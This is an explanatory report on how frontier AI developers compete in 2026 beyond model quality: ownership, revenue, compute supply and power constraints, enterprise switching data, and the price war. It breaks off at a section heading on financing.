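# Competition among frontier AI developers beyond model performance: trust, safety reputation, compute access and government contracts

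## The competing firms and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level available. Five American developers matter most in late 2026: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and makes the Muse models; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok and is now part of his rocket company SpaceX.

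Test scores get most of the public attention, but the people who buy, build, finance and regulate frontier AI models also care about price, spare capacity, data handling, and a developer's safety record and standing with governments. Safety is the hardest of these to value because caution can attract some customers and drive away others, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

### From chip makers to buyers

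An AI model depends on a chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom helps large technology companies design their own. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the chips these companies design. Cloud companies buy the finished chips, install them in data centres and rent them out. The largest, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Smaller firms such as CoreWeave, known as neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. Frontier developers need compute (chips, data centres and electricity) both to train their models and to run them for customers. Those customers include individuals, businesses, government agencies, and software firms that build the models into their own products.

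One company can operate at several levels of the AI supply chain. Google designs AI chips called tensor processing units (TPUs), runs a cloud, and trains Gemini. It also sells TPU capacity to its rival Anthropic. Broadcom will design and supply about 3.5 gigawatts of that capacity under an April 2026 agreement, according to the brokerage InterCapital (2026).

Individuals and office workers usually pay AI developers a monthly subscription. Software firms pay per token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or produces. Large companies and governments buy licences that cover a whole organisation, often through a cloud company that keeps part of the price. Advertising is a newer source of revenue, and on ChatGPT it now brings in about $3 billion a year, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

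Much of this money then pays for compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies costs of nearly $19 billion against revenue of $33.2 billion. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September, nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That sum consists of payments for cloud computing and a share of OpenAI's sales. Some money also comes back as investment. Six chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

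AI developers and their suppliers all depend on what buyers spend, so weak revenue at a developer quickly hurts its suppliers. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's 8% on 4 December 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). A Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive the day before had also unsettled Nvidia's shares.

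### The five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies with unusual ownership and control. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's commercial arm and held equity and share rights in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, owns about 13% of OpenAI, according to Agência Estado's *SoftBank investe mais US$ 10 bilhões na OpenAI*. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

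The other developers belong to larger companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, can fund Google DeepMind from search advertising. Meta also has advertising income, and it can offer its models to the 3.64 billion people who use its apps each day (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 (Nairametrics, 2026, *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion*). The cost is heavy even for rich parent companies. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*), and Meta's shortfall was $2.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

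Their revenue figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's is a run rate, which projects sales from a short period over a full year, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates this. The method makes a large difference. In October a figure of about $50 billion replaced an earlier $70 billion, and the difference came from the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Anthropic's figure comes from its S-1 prospectus, which a US company files before selling shares to the public, and the company is legally liable for its contents. Alphabet publishes no revenue for Google DeepMind. The nearest figure is Google Cloud's revenue, reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), which also includes sales of ordinary computing and storage. SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting data centres to other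 developers, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, so that revenue is a poor measure of demand for Grok.

| Developer | Owner | Where its compute comes from | Main customers | Latest revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation in control; SoftBank and Microsoft hold large stakes | Microsoft, Oracle | ChatGPT users, businesses, advertisers | About $50 billion annualised, end of November 2026 | Forlini; Ámbito |
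| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google's own data centres and TPU chips, plus capacity from SpaceX | 1 billion Gemini app users; Google Cloud customers | $30.7 billion for Google Cloud, third quarter | Xinhua; KSL |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, with the co-founders in control; Amazon and Google hold large stakes | Amazon, Google, SpaceX | Businesses, especially for writing software | $17.0 billion, third quarter | The Tech Portal; Financial Express |
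| Meta | Public shareholders | Mostly its own data centres | Users of its social apps | $64.6 billion for the whole company, third quarter | Gerut; Veiga |
| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX's own data centres | Users of Grok and the social network X | $7.6 billion for all SpaceX's AI business, third quarter | KSL |

### Why the best model does not settle the contest

Leads in capability don't last long. In June 2026 PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses companies for investors, gave Anthropic 9.0 out of 10 for the durability of its advantage, partly because Claude Opus 4.8 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 10.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. By September OpenAI had released GPT-6, and its sales jumped. Its next model, GPT-6.2, disappointed users, and in late November a new Google model, Neon, drew good reviews. The Wall Street Journal charted business spending through OpenRouter,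 a service that passes customers' requests to many models. OpenAI's share, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60%, then fell to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's customers can change models far more easily than a bank with a signed contract, so the whole market probably moves more slowly than this.

Performance still matters a great deal. The Journal's sources attribute OpenAI's stalled revenue at least partly to a model that people did not like. SpaceX nearly tripled its computing capacity in a year, to 1.7 gigawatts, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*, but rivals still overshadow Grok. A developer needs a strong model to be considered at all, but its success after that depends on other factors.

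For much everyday work, several models are good enough. A company that wants to sort customer emails or summarise meetings has little reason to pay for the strongest one. Some companies were already looking at cheaper models by June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. Models also differ by task. One early tester of GPT-6.2 preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for coding but highly praised how OpenAI's product operates a computer. Buyers therefore commonly keep more than one supplier. OpenAI's run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter while Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, which suggests that the two companies were not simply taking customers from each other.

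Consumer reach also matters. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, acknowledged Claude's strength with businesses but called it "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in a statement for MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Google can put Gemini in front of anyone who uses its search engine. Meta also has an enormous audience, but by October only a little over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the AI agent it launched in August.

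### Who decides

Customers, staff, investors and governments determine how a developer fares. Some customers are large enough to matter individually. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 that brought in at least $10 million.

Staff matter because there are so few of them. Anthropic took in more than $6.6 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees over the same period. Researchers who can train a frontier model can choose where they work, and a company's attitude to safety may be one reason they join or leave.

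Investors cover the gap between what developers earn and what they spend. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. Axios suggested in June that some investors might value Anthropic less highly because its legal form obliges it to weigh a public mission against profit. Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offer price on 4 December, which hardly proves that investors value the mission but shows that it did not deter them.

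Governments buy models, regulate them, and can stop a developer from selling them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

### What buyers mean by trust

Trust, in this market, is a buyer's willingness to depend on a supplier. Buyers can have at least five different things in mind.

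Customers may want output they can rely on. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. A company that gives a model that much work cannot check every line, so it needs the model to be right nearly all the time.

People may be thinking of their data when they decide whether to let Meta's Muse handle their private affairs. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Meta plans to appeal. The events date from the 2010s and involved no frontier model, but people may well remember them.

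Buyers may also worry about harm. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations for cybersecurity work, because of what the model could do, according to Financial Express (2026). A buyer may also fear losing access. A business that builds its products on Claude depends indirectly on computing that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, the owner of a competitor. Some buyers also need a politically acceptable supplier. The Pentagon barred Anthropic after the company refused to lift restrictions on military use of its models.

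A developer cannot always satisfy all of these at once. Limiting access to Mythos Preview reduced the risk of misuse, but it also kept the tool from security firms outside the chosen group. To catch a customer who is using a model to plan an attack, a developer has to inspect some of what customers type, but a hospital with confidential records would much prefer no inspection. Anthropic opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which gives buyers who fear those uses a reason to trust it more. It also gives a defence ministry a reason to trust the company less, since a supplier that sets its own limits on military use might withhold the model when soldiers are relying on it.

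### Safety reputation and safe conduct

A developer's safety reputation is what outsiders believe about how carefully it tests, restricts and reports on its models, which can differ from its actual conduct. Most testing happens inside the company, so outsiders rely on indirect evidence, some of it much stronger than the rest.

On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and wrote that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise may well be sincere, but a careless company could have made the same one. Holding back Mythos Preview is better evidence of a commitment to safety because Anthropic gave up possible sales, although a restricted launch also advertises how powerful a model is. The prospectus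 is stronger evidence than the promise but weaker than the restricted launch. More than 90 of its 400 pages deal with risks, and the company could face legal claims if it misled investors, but lawyers also list risks to protect a company from later lawsuits.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a form that requires directors to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The form allows managers to be cautious but doesn't oblige them to delay any particular model, so it is weaker evidence of caution than it looks.

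A developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little may get no credit for its safety work, while one that talks well about safety may get more than it deserves. A coalition of advocacy organisations makes roughly the second charge in a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions the lawsuit alongside Amodei's calls for the industry to slow down. A court may need years to test the claim, and the lawsuit can damage the companies' reputations long before then, whether or not the claim is true.

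## How businesses choose and switch AI suppliers

Most businesses choose an AI supplier more than once, based on the evidence available at the time. They try a model, check the terms, sign an agreement, and then change how much work they send to the model from month to month. Price, quality, capacity, data terms and safety matter at different points in this process.

### The steps of a purchase

A purchase usually starts small. An employee opens a free account, or a team puts a subscription on a company card, and they find out how well the model does their own work. Quality matters most at this point because little money is at stake. The median firm spends about $16 per employee per month on AI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Ara Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, which supplies corporate cards and bill-payment software and publishes statistics on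 its customers' purchases. New buyers' preferences can change fast. In early December 2025, OpenAI led Anthropic by 60 to 40 in spending by Ramp customers buying AI tools for the first time, but by March Anthropic was taking more than 73% of that spending, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026).

Once staff want to put company information into the model, the firm's lawyers and security team get involved. They need to know how long the supplier stores what users type, who can read it, and whether the terms fit the promises the firm has made to its own customers. A supplier can lose a sale at this step however good its model is, and a safety measure can be the cause if it conflicts with those promises. Retool, which makes software-development tools, has agreed in most of its contracts to delete customers' data. Anthropic decided to keep data from users of its Fable 5 model for 30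 days for safety purposes, so Retool never used the model, its chief executive David Hsu told The Wall Street Journal in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. Anthropic has since given some customers control of the stored data.

Price becomes more important when buyers negotiate a contract. Small firms pay the published price by card and commit to very little, while large ones may buy tokens in advance at a discount. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian reports that businesses that have signed or seen such deals say the customer has more bargaining power and few contracts commit a buyer to more than its normal spending. When a contract does require more, the developer gives a discount in return. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts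 once a customer uses up its prepaid tokens, which has let OpenAI win business with more flexible terms.

A business can buy access to a model directly from its developer or through a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell models on their cloud platforms (Bedrock, Vertex AI and the Azure marketplace), and a large company often already has a contract, security approval and billing set up with one of the three. This gives cloud companies a hold on customers that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. Ramp (2026) described Google and Microsoft as having an indirect lock-in, while customers of OpenAI and Anthropic were reluctant to commit to either.

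Many firms then spread their work over several models. In Kharazian's October figures, 44.8% of Ramp's firms paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Those shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid any AI supplier, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is half of all the firms that paid for AI. The overlap is larger still among firms that use model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including cheap Chinese and open-source ones. In June, 85.8% of those firms also used OpenAI and 93.2% used Anthropic, according to Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), so they mostly used the cheap models in addition to the expensive ones.

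Firms can also divide a single task between models. Switchyard, a tool from Nvidia, sends routine steps to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model. In one coding job Ramp ran, OpenAI's inexpensive Luna model handled 58 turns and the stronger Sol model handled the last five. Ramp sells a routing product that includes Switchyard, so it had an incentive to pick a flattering example, but the method is simple enough that the saving is plausible. Other companies have made a cheaper model the default for all staff, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

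Capacity matters most once people depend on a model every day. Claude's users faced frequent outages and usage limits in the spring, and firms with a second supplier could send their work there when this happened.

A firm that pays two suppliers can switch by sending more of its work to one of them, without cancelling either contract. When Anthropic took the lead in Ramp's count of business adoption, Kharazian wrote in Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) that OpenAI's coding tool Codex did the same tasks more cheaply than Claude and that the cost of moving was minimal. Moving is harder when a firm has built its AI agents on one developer's platform, the software that controls which agents run, what each can access and what happens when a step fails. The firm would have to rebuild much of that elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that developers are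 deliberately moving into these platforms because models alone are too easy to replace. If they are right, switching is easy today partly because the market is young.

### What the 2026 figures measure

Ramp's best-known figure is the percentage of businesses in its sample that pay a given AI supplier anything. The sample now includes more than 85,000 American firms, and Ramp identifies their AI purchases from receipts, invoices and bank transfers (Ramp, 2026). By this measure, Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%. In October, the latest month, it led by 44.8% to 40.6%.

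Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI in May rather than April. In June, Ramp revised its method to capture more spending by large companies. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) then put Anthropic at 41.0% of firms, up 2.5 points in a month, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1 points. Subtracting those changes gives revised April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, so OpenAI was still slightly ahead that month under the new method. The revision also accounts for some of Anthropic's apparent climb since April.

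Ramp also measures developers' shares of token spending among a smaller group of firms that use its product for managing token costs. OpenAI was briefly ahead in mid-September, but Anthropic's share rose from 51.3% in the week to 25 September to 60.5% in the week to 23 October, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. By the week to 15 November, Anthropic had 58.7% and OpenAI 37.2%, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German website for investors. Ramp says this group does not represent all AI spending by its customers, though the direction is similar.

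Both Ramp measures omit free accounts and employees who pay for AI themselves, so they probably understate use of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is the most popular consumer product (Axios, *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead*, 2026). They over-represent technology companies. They also exclude large corporations that manage their expenses through other companies, such as American Express (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026). Ramp also has competing commercial interests. Its routing product sells better if customers believe that cheap models are good enough, but it shares many investors with Anthropic (Freedom Bunker, *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending*, 2026). Neither interest changes the invoices, but either could affect which findings Ramp publicises.

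OpenRouter measures spending that passes through its own service. Among some 120,000 companies that used both developers' tools there, Anthropic's share of their spending fell from about three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September, according to Hindustan Times. On 30 November, Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026 (EconoTimes, *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter*, 2026). OpenRouter's users are mostly AI start-ups and independent developers. Chinese open-source models now account for more than half of its usage (Asplund, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, 2026). Only 6.4% of the AI-buying firms in Ramp's sample used any model-serving platform in August.

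In August, VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 169 people, most of whom make or influence decisions to buy AI, at organisations with at least 100 employees. Of these organisations, 75 used OpenAI's agent tools, and 52 of those (69%) called OpenAI their primary platform. Anthropic's tools were used by 45, and only 17 of those (38%) called Anthropic primary (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The gap is too wide to be due to chance in a small sample, but the respondents chose to take part, and most came from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. Microsoft led the same survey in the spring, Anthropic in June and Microsoft again in July, as the mix of respondents changed, so OpenAI's lead in August may not last.

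Respondents were also interested in Anthropic as a supplier. Of the 121 organisations that named platforms they might adopt, add or replace within a year, 36 named Anthropic and 41 named OpenAI, which already had far more users.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published another widely cited estimate in December 2025. It put Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. The estimate covered only spending on API access, which lets a firm's own software call a model, and left out chatbot subscriptions, where OpenAI is strong.

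| Measure | Who is in the sample | Anthropic | OpenAI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms paying, October 2026 | US firms that use Ramp's cards or bill payment | 44.8% | 40.6% | Kharazian |
| Share of spending on tokens, week to 23 October 2026 | Ramp customers that use its token-cost product | 60.5% | 35.1% | Ramp |
| Share of the two developers' combined spending, September 2026 | About 120,000 companies on OpenRouter | About half | About half | Hindustan Times |
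| Primary agent platform, August 2026 | 162 organisations with 100 or more employees | 11% | 33% | Marshall |
| Share of API spending, 2025 | Companies in Menlo Ventures' estimate | 40% | 27% | Axios |

### Why the figures disagree

The sources disagree partly because they sample different businesses. Google received only 1.9% of token spending in Ramp's October data, yet 24% of VentureBeat's respondents named it as their primary agent platform, more than named Anthropic. VentureBeat's sample is likely to include mid-sized manufacturers that already use Google's cloud, while Ramp's is likely to include San Francisco start-ups with Ramp cards.

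Because a few firms spend so much, the supplier with the most customers may not be the one with the most revenue. Kharazian found that 1% of Ramp's businesses account for about 80% of the whole sample's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, more than 600 times what the median firm spends. Most of these heavy users are technology, finance and technical services companies that depend on venture capital.

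A supplier can have more customers than a rival but receive much less of the spending. In a hypothetical market of 100 firms, supplier A has 45 customers that each pay $1,000 a month. Supplier B has 40 customers, of which 39 pay $1,000 each and one, a start-up whose AI agents write code all day, pays $336,000. A receives $45,000 a month and B receives $375,000, or 89% of the total. The start-up alone accounts for 80% of all spending, the same share as Ramp's top 1%.

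Suppose the start-up now moves half its budget to A. A's share of spending rises from 11% to 51%, but its share of firms rises by only one point. Reliance can differ from both measures. If 30 of B's customers run their main systems on B, and only 15 of A's run theirs on A, B would lead by two to one in a survey of primary suppliers, even though A receives slightly more of the money that month.

The share of firms on Ramp that paid OpenAI barely moved, from 39.5% in May to 40.6% in October. But OpenAI's share of spending on OpenRouter roughly doubled between January and September, and its share of spending on Ramp was briefly higher than Anthropic's. Firms that already paid both developers were moving work between them, which a count of customers hardly shows. Kharazian himself has questioned the value of the count now that more than half of businesses pay for AI and many pay for several models.

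The share of firms paying a supplier is a fair guide to how widely businesses have accepted it, and the share of spending is a better guide to its revenue. But revenue that comes from a few customers can change quickly. Freedom Bunker cites an estimate by the data company YipitData that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. Two unnamed customers brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025.

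### The price war

The cost of AI became a serious problem for heavy users in the spring. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. Developers earn more when customers use more tokens, and more still when those tokens come from expensive models, so they had little reason to help customers cut costs.

OpenAI changed its approach in June, releasing GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, at different prices. Soon afterwards it cut the price of Luna by 80% and of Terra by 20%. By early September Ramp's customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic an average of $0.68 per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March. Ramp calculates this average by dividing total spending by total tokens, so the drop reflects both price cuts and customers moving to cheaper models.

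Anthropic responded with Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, promoting both as cheaper to run. OpenAI had meanwhile cut the price of its newer GPT-6 Luna to $0.10 per million input tokens. Fifteen days later, Anthropic matched that price with Haiku 5.5, according to *Haiku 5.5发布，Anthropic开始撒钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than the model it replaced, and Anthropic puts the average saving at about 75%, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5*. Anthropic also halved the price of having Sonnet 5.5 reread text it has already processed, which makes up much of the cost of long agent tasks. It began giving Max subscribers $100 or $200 of free API credit a month, nearly as much as their subscription costs.

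Customers responded to lower prices by using more tokens. In the four weeks to 23 October, the number of tokens in Ramp's sample rose by 37%, but spending on them rose by only 9%. OpenAI's average price fell by 42% and Anthropic's by 16%. Falling prices make share of spending a less reliable measure of popularity. OpenAI lost nine percentage points of spending share over those weeks, although its customers bought about a quarter more tokens from it.

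Businesses sometimes choose a supplier despite its higher prices. In July Anthropic received 65.1% of the money spent through a service run by the software company Vercel but supplied only 30% of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026). Its average token therefore cost more than four times as much as the average token from other suppliers. Many customers evidently thought Claude was worth the higher price, at least for some tasks.

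Sales of Fable 5 suggest a limit to that willingness. Kharazian called it the best AI model yet released, and it cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. A month after launch, it made up 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they paid, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*. He concluded that the extra performance was not worth the price to most businesses. But Fable 5 also came with the 30-day data rule and with guardrails that some users disliked, and the figures cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of price.

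### Why buyers say they move

Businesses mention cost most often. Hsu said that GPT-5.6 was the main reason Retool now mostly uses OpenAI, and estimated that the company spends about 20% less than it would with Anthropic. Retool earns more when models are cheaper, so it has a stronger motive to look for low prices than a company that uses AI only to help its own staff. Michael Szklarski, co-founder of the video game company ReadyM, often needs the most advanced models and prefers Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but he still wanted to talk to Anthropic's engineers about reducing the bill.

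Some buyers dislike depending on one supplier. David Zhu, chief executive of the sales software company Reevo, gave this as his second reason, after cost, for moving work from Anthropic to OpenAI. "The honeymoon phase of being tied to one model maker is gone," he said, adding that his preference could change again.

Guardrails and company policies also drive some customers away. The Wall Street Journal reported that some Claude users objected to the restrictions on Fable 5, without saying how many. Ramp's newsletter in May mentioned customers who had turned against OpenAI or Anthropic over policy positions, product changes or billing changes. None of the founders quoted by the Journal named a developer's safety record as a reason to choose it. The article was about prices and quoted only a handful of start-up executives, so a hospital or a bank might well have answered differently.

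In its own survey, VentureBeat asked a broader group of buyers what worried them most about letting a model developer control their AI agents. The most common answer, from 28%, was losing flexibility across models and tools. Lock-in to one supplier came fourth, at 16%. These two overlapping worries account for 44% of answers, so a large minority of these buyers mainly feared losing the freedom to switch. However, the question was about control of agents, so the survey does not measure how the same people would rank safety against price or quality when choosing a model.

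## Why computing capacity limits what a developer can sell

A business can move its work only to a developer with enough spare computing capacity. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but a language model uses computing power for every token it produces, so each new customer takes up chips that the developer has to own or rent. When those chips are fully used, the developer has to turn work away, even if it has the best model on the market.

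### What developers use compute for

Training a new model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Before training, researchers run many smaller experiments to find out which methods are worth the expense. Once the model is finished, the developer needs chips to run it for customers. Developers also use their own models heavily, for example to write code.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but only $2.38 billion of that, or 27%, went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The site estimates that serving free users cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Revenue in the same period was $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent on serving paying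 customers.

That ratio encourages moving chips from research to serving customers whenever demand rises. The extra sales come at once, while the harm to the next model appears months later. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. The $7 figure also partly reflects a chip shortage, since Anthropic would probably have spent more on serving customers if it had had more chips.

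### Anthropic's shortage in spring 2026

Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The chips it had in April 2026 therefore depended largely on forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 (The Decoder, 2026) to about $47 billion by May (Hindustan Times, 2026), a fivefold increase in five months that hardly any company would plan for.

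A developer without enough computing capacity can set rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use in a given period, or it can accept every request and risk a breakdown. Anthropic's outages became frequent from mid-February. In March, a record number of people joined Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the company then introduced new limits, according to The Independent's *Anthropic throttles Claude as demand for ChatGPT rival surges* (2026). The dispute apparently attracted more users than Anthropic could serve properly.

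Claude's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, The Decoder reported, which means it was down for almost 23 hours. Established cloud companies typically maintain 99.99%, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. Retool's chief executive, Hsu, preferred Claude Opus 4.6, but the company had already moved to OpenAI by 8 April because Claude kept going down. Other large customers left for the same reason, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026), though nobody has published a count. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI that spring in Ramp's count of the firms paying each developer, so it must have gained more firms than it lost to outages.

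Users also complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse, and many suspected that the company was quietly saving compute. Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand, Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April. In an internal memo, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic misstep". On 24 April Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had since traced the decline in Claude Code to three of its own engineering mistakes and reset all subscribers' usage limits. So the shortage explains the outages and limits better than it explains the complaints about quality. Anthropic did acknowledge that demand had put "inevitable strain" on its reliability and performance, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*.

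In April Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). SpaceX provided capacity sooner. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take over the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. At the same time it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits, ended the tighter limits at peak times for individual subscribers and raised the API limits for its Opus models, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. A lack of chips was almost certainly the reason for the earlier limits, since Anthropic loosened them as soon as it secured more.

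Demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity again in the third quarter, and the company bought $5 billion of short-term compute at well above its long-term prices. Compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). On revenue of $17 billion, that increase equals $1.7 billion. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but this was due more to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations than to compute costs. Without the charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion.

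### Chips, power and neighbours

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that supply meets only about 70% of demand, according to a September article by 鲍 and 张 on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. This shortage gives an advantage to buyers who ordered early or can pay in advance.

A finished AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data quickly. Joining these parts on a single base is a separate step called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging can delay a chip even when the processor is ready. In November, the International Energy Agency named both as limits on data-centre growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. A developer that designs its own chips, as OpenAI is doing with Broadcom, also needs memory and packaging. Broadcom plans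 to install 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip in its 2027 financial year, but warned that land, power and data-centre shells would determine when that capacity could start operating.

One gigawatt could power about 750,000 American homes. A site that uses that much electricity may need new power lines and substations before the grid operator can connect it, and someone has to pay for them. On 18 June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

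Some projects avoid part of the wait by generating their own electricity. The neocloud Nscale plans a West Virginia campus with an on-site power plant, at a total cost of about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. Anthropic has signed for 460 megawatts there, after Microsoft abandoned its plans for the site in the summer. The first hardware will not start running until late 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* (2026), so the contract will do little to ease shortages before then.

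Local opposition can stop a data centre project that has both money and chips. On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents worry about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed for its own data centres, and to cover price rises caused by its demand where no new generation is available. It was still working out what to do about the capacity it leases in existing data centres, which is a large gap in the promise because Anthropic rents so much of its compute.

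Siting is also a problem abroad. OpenAI has paused a project in the United Kingdom because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

### Who can borrow the money

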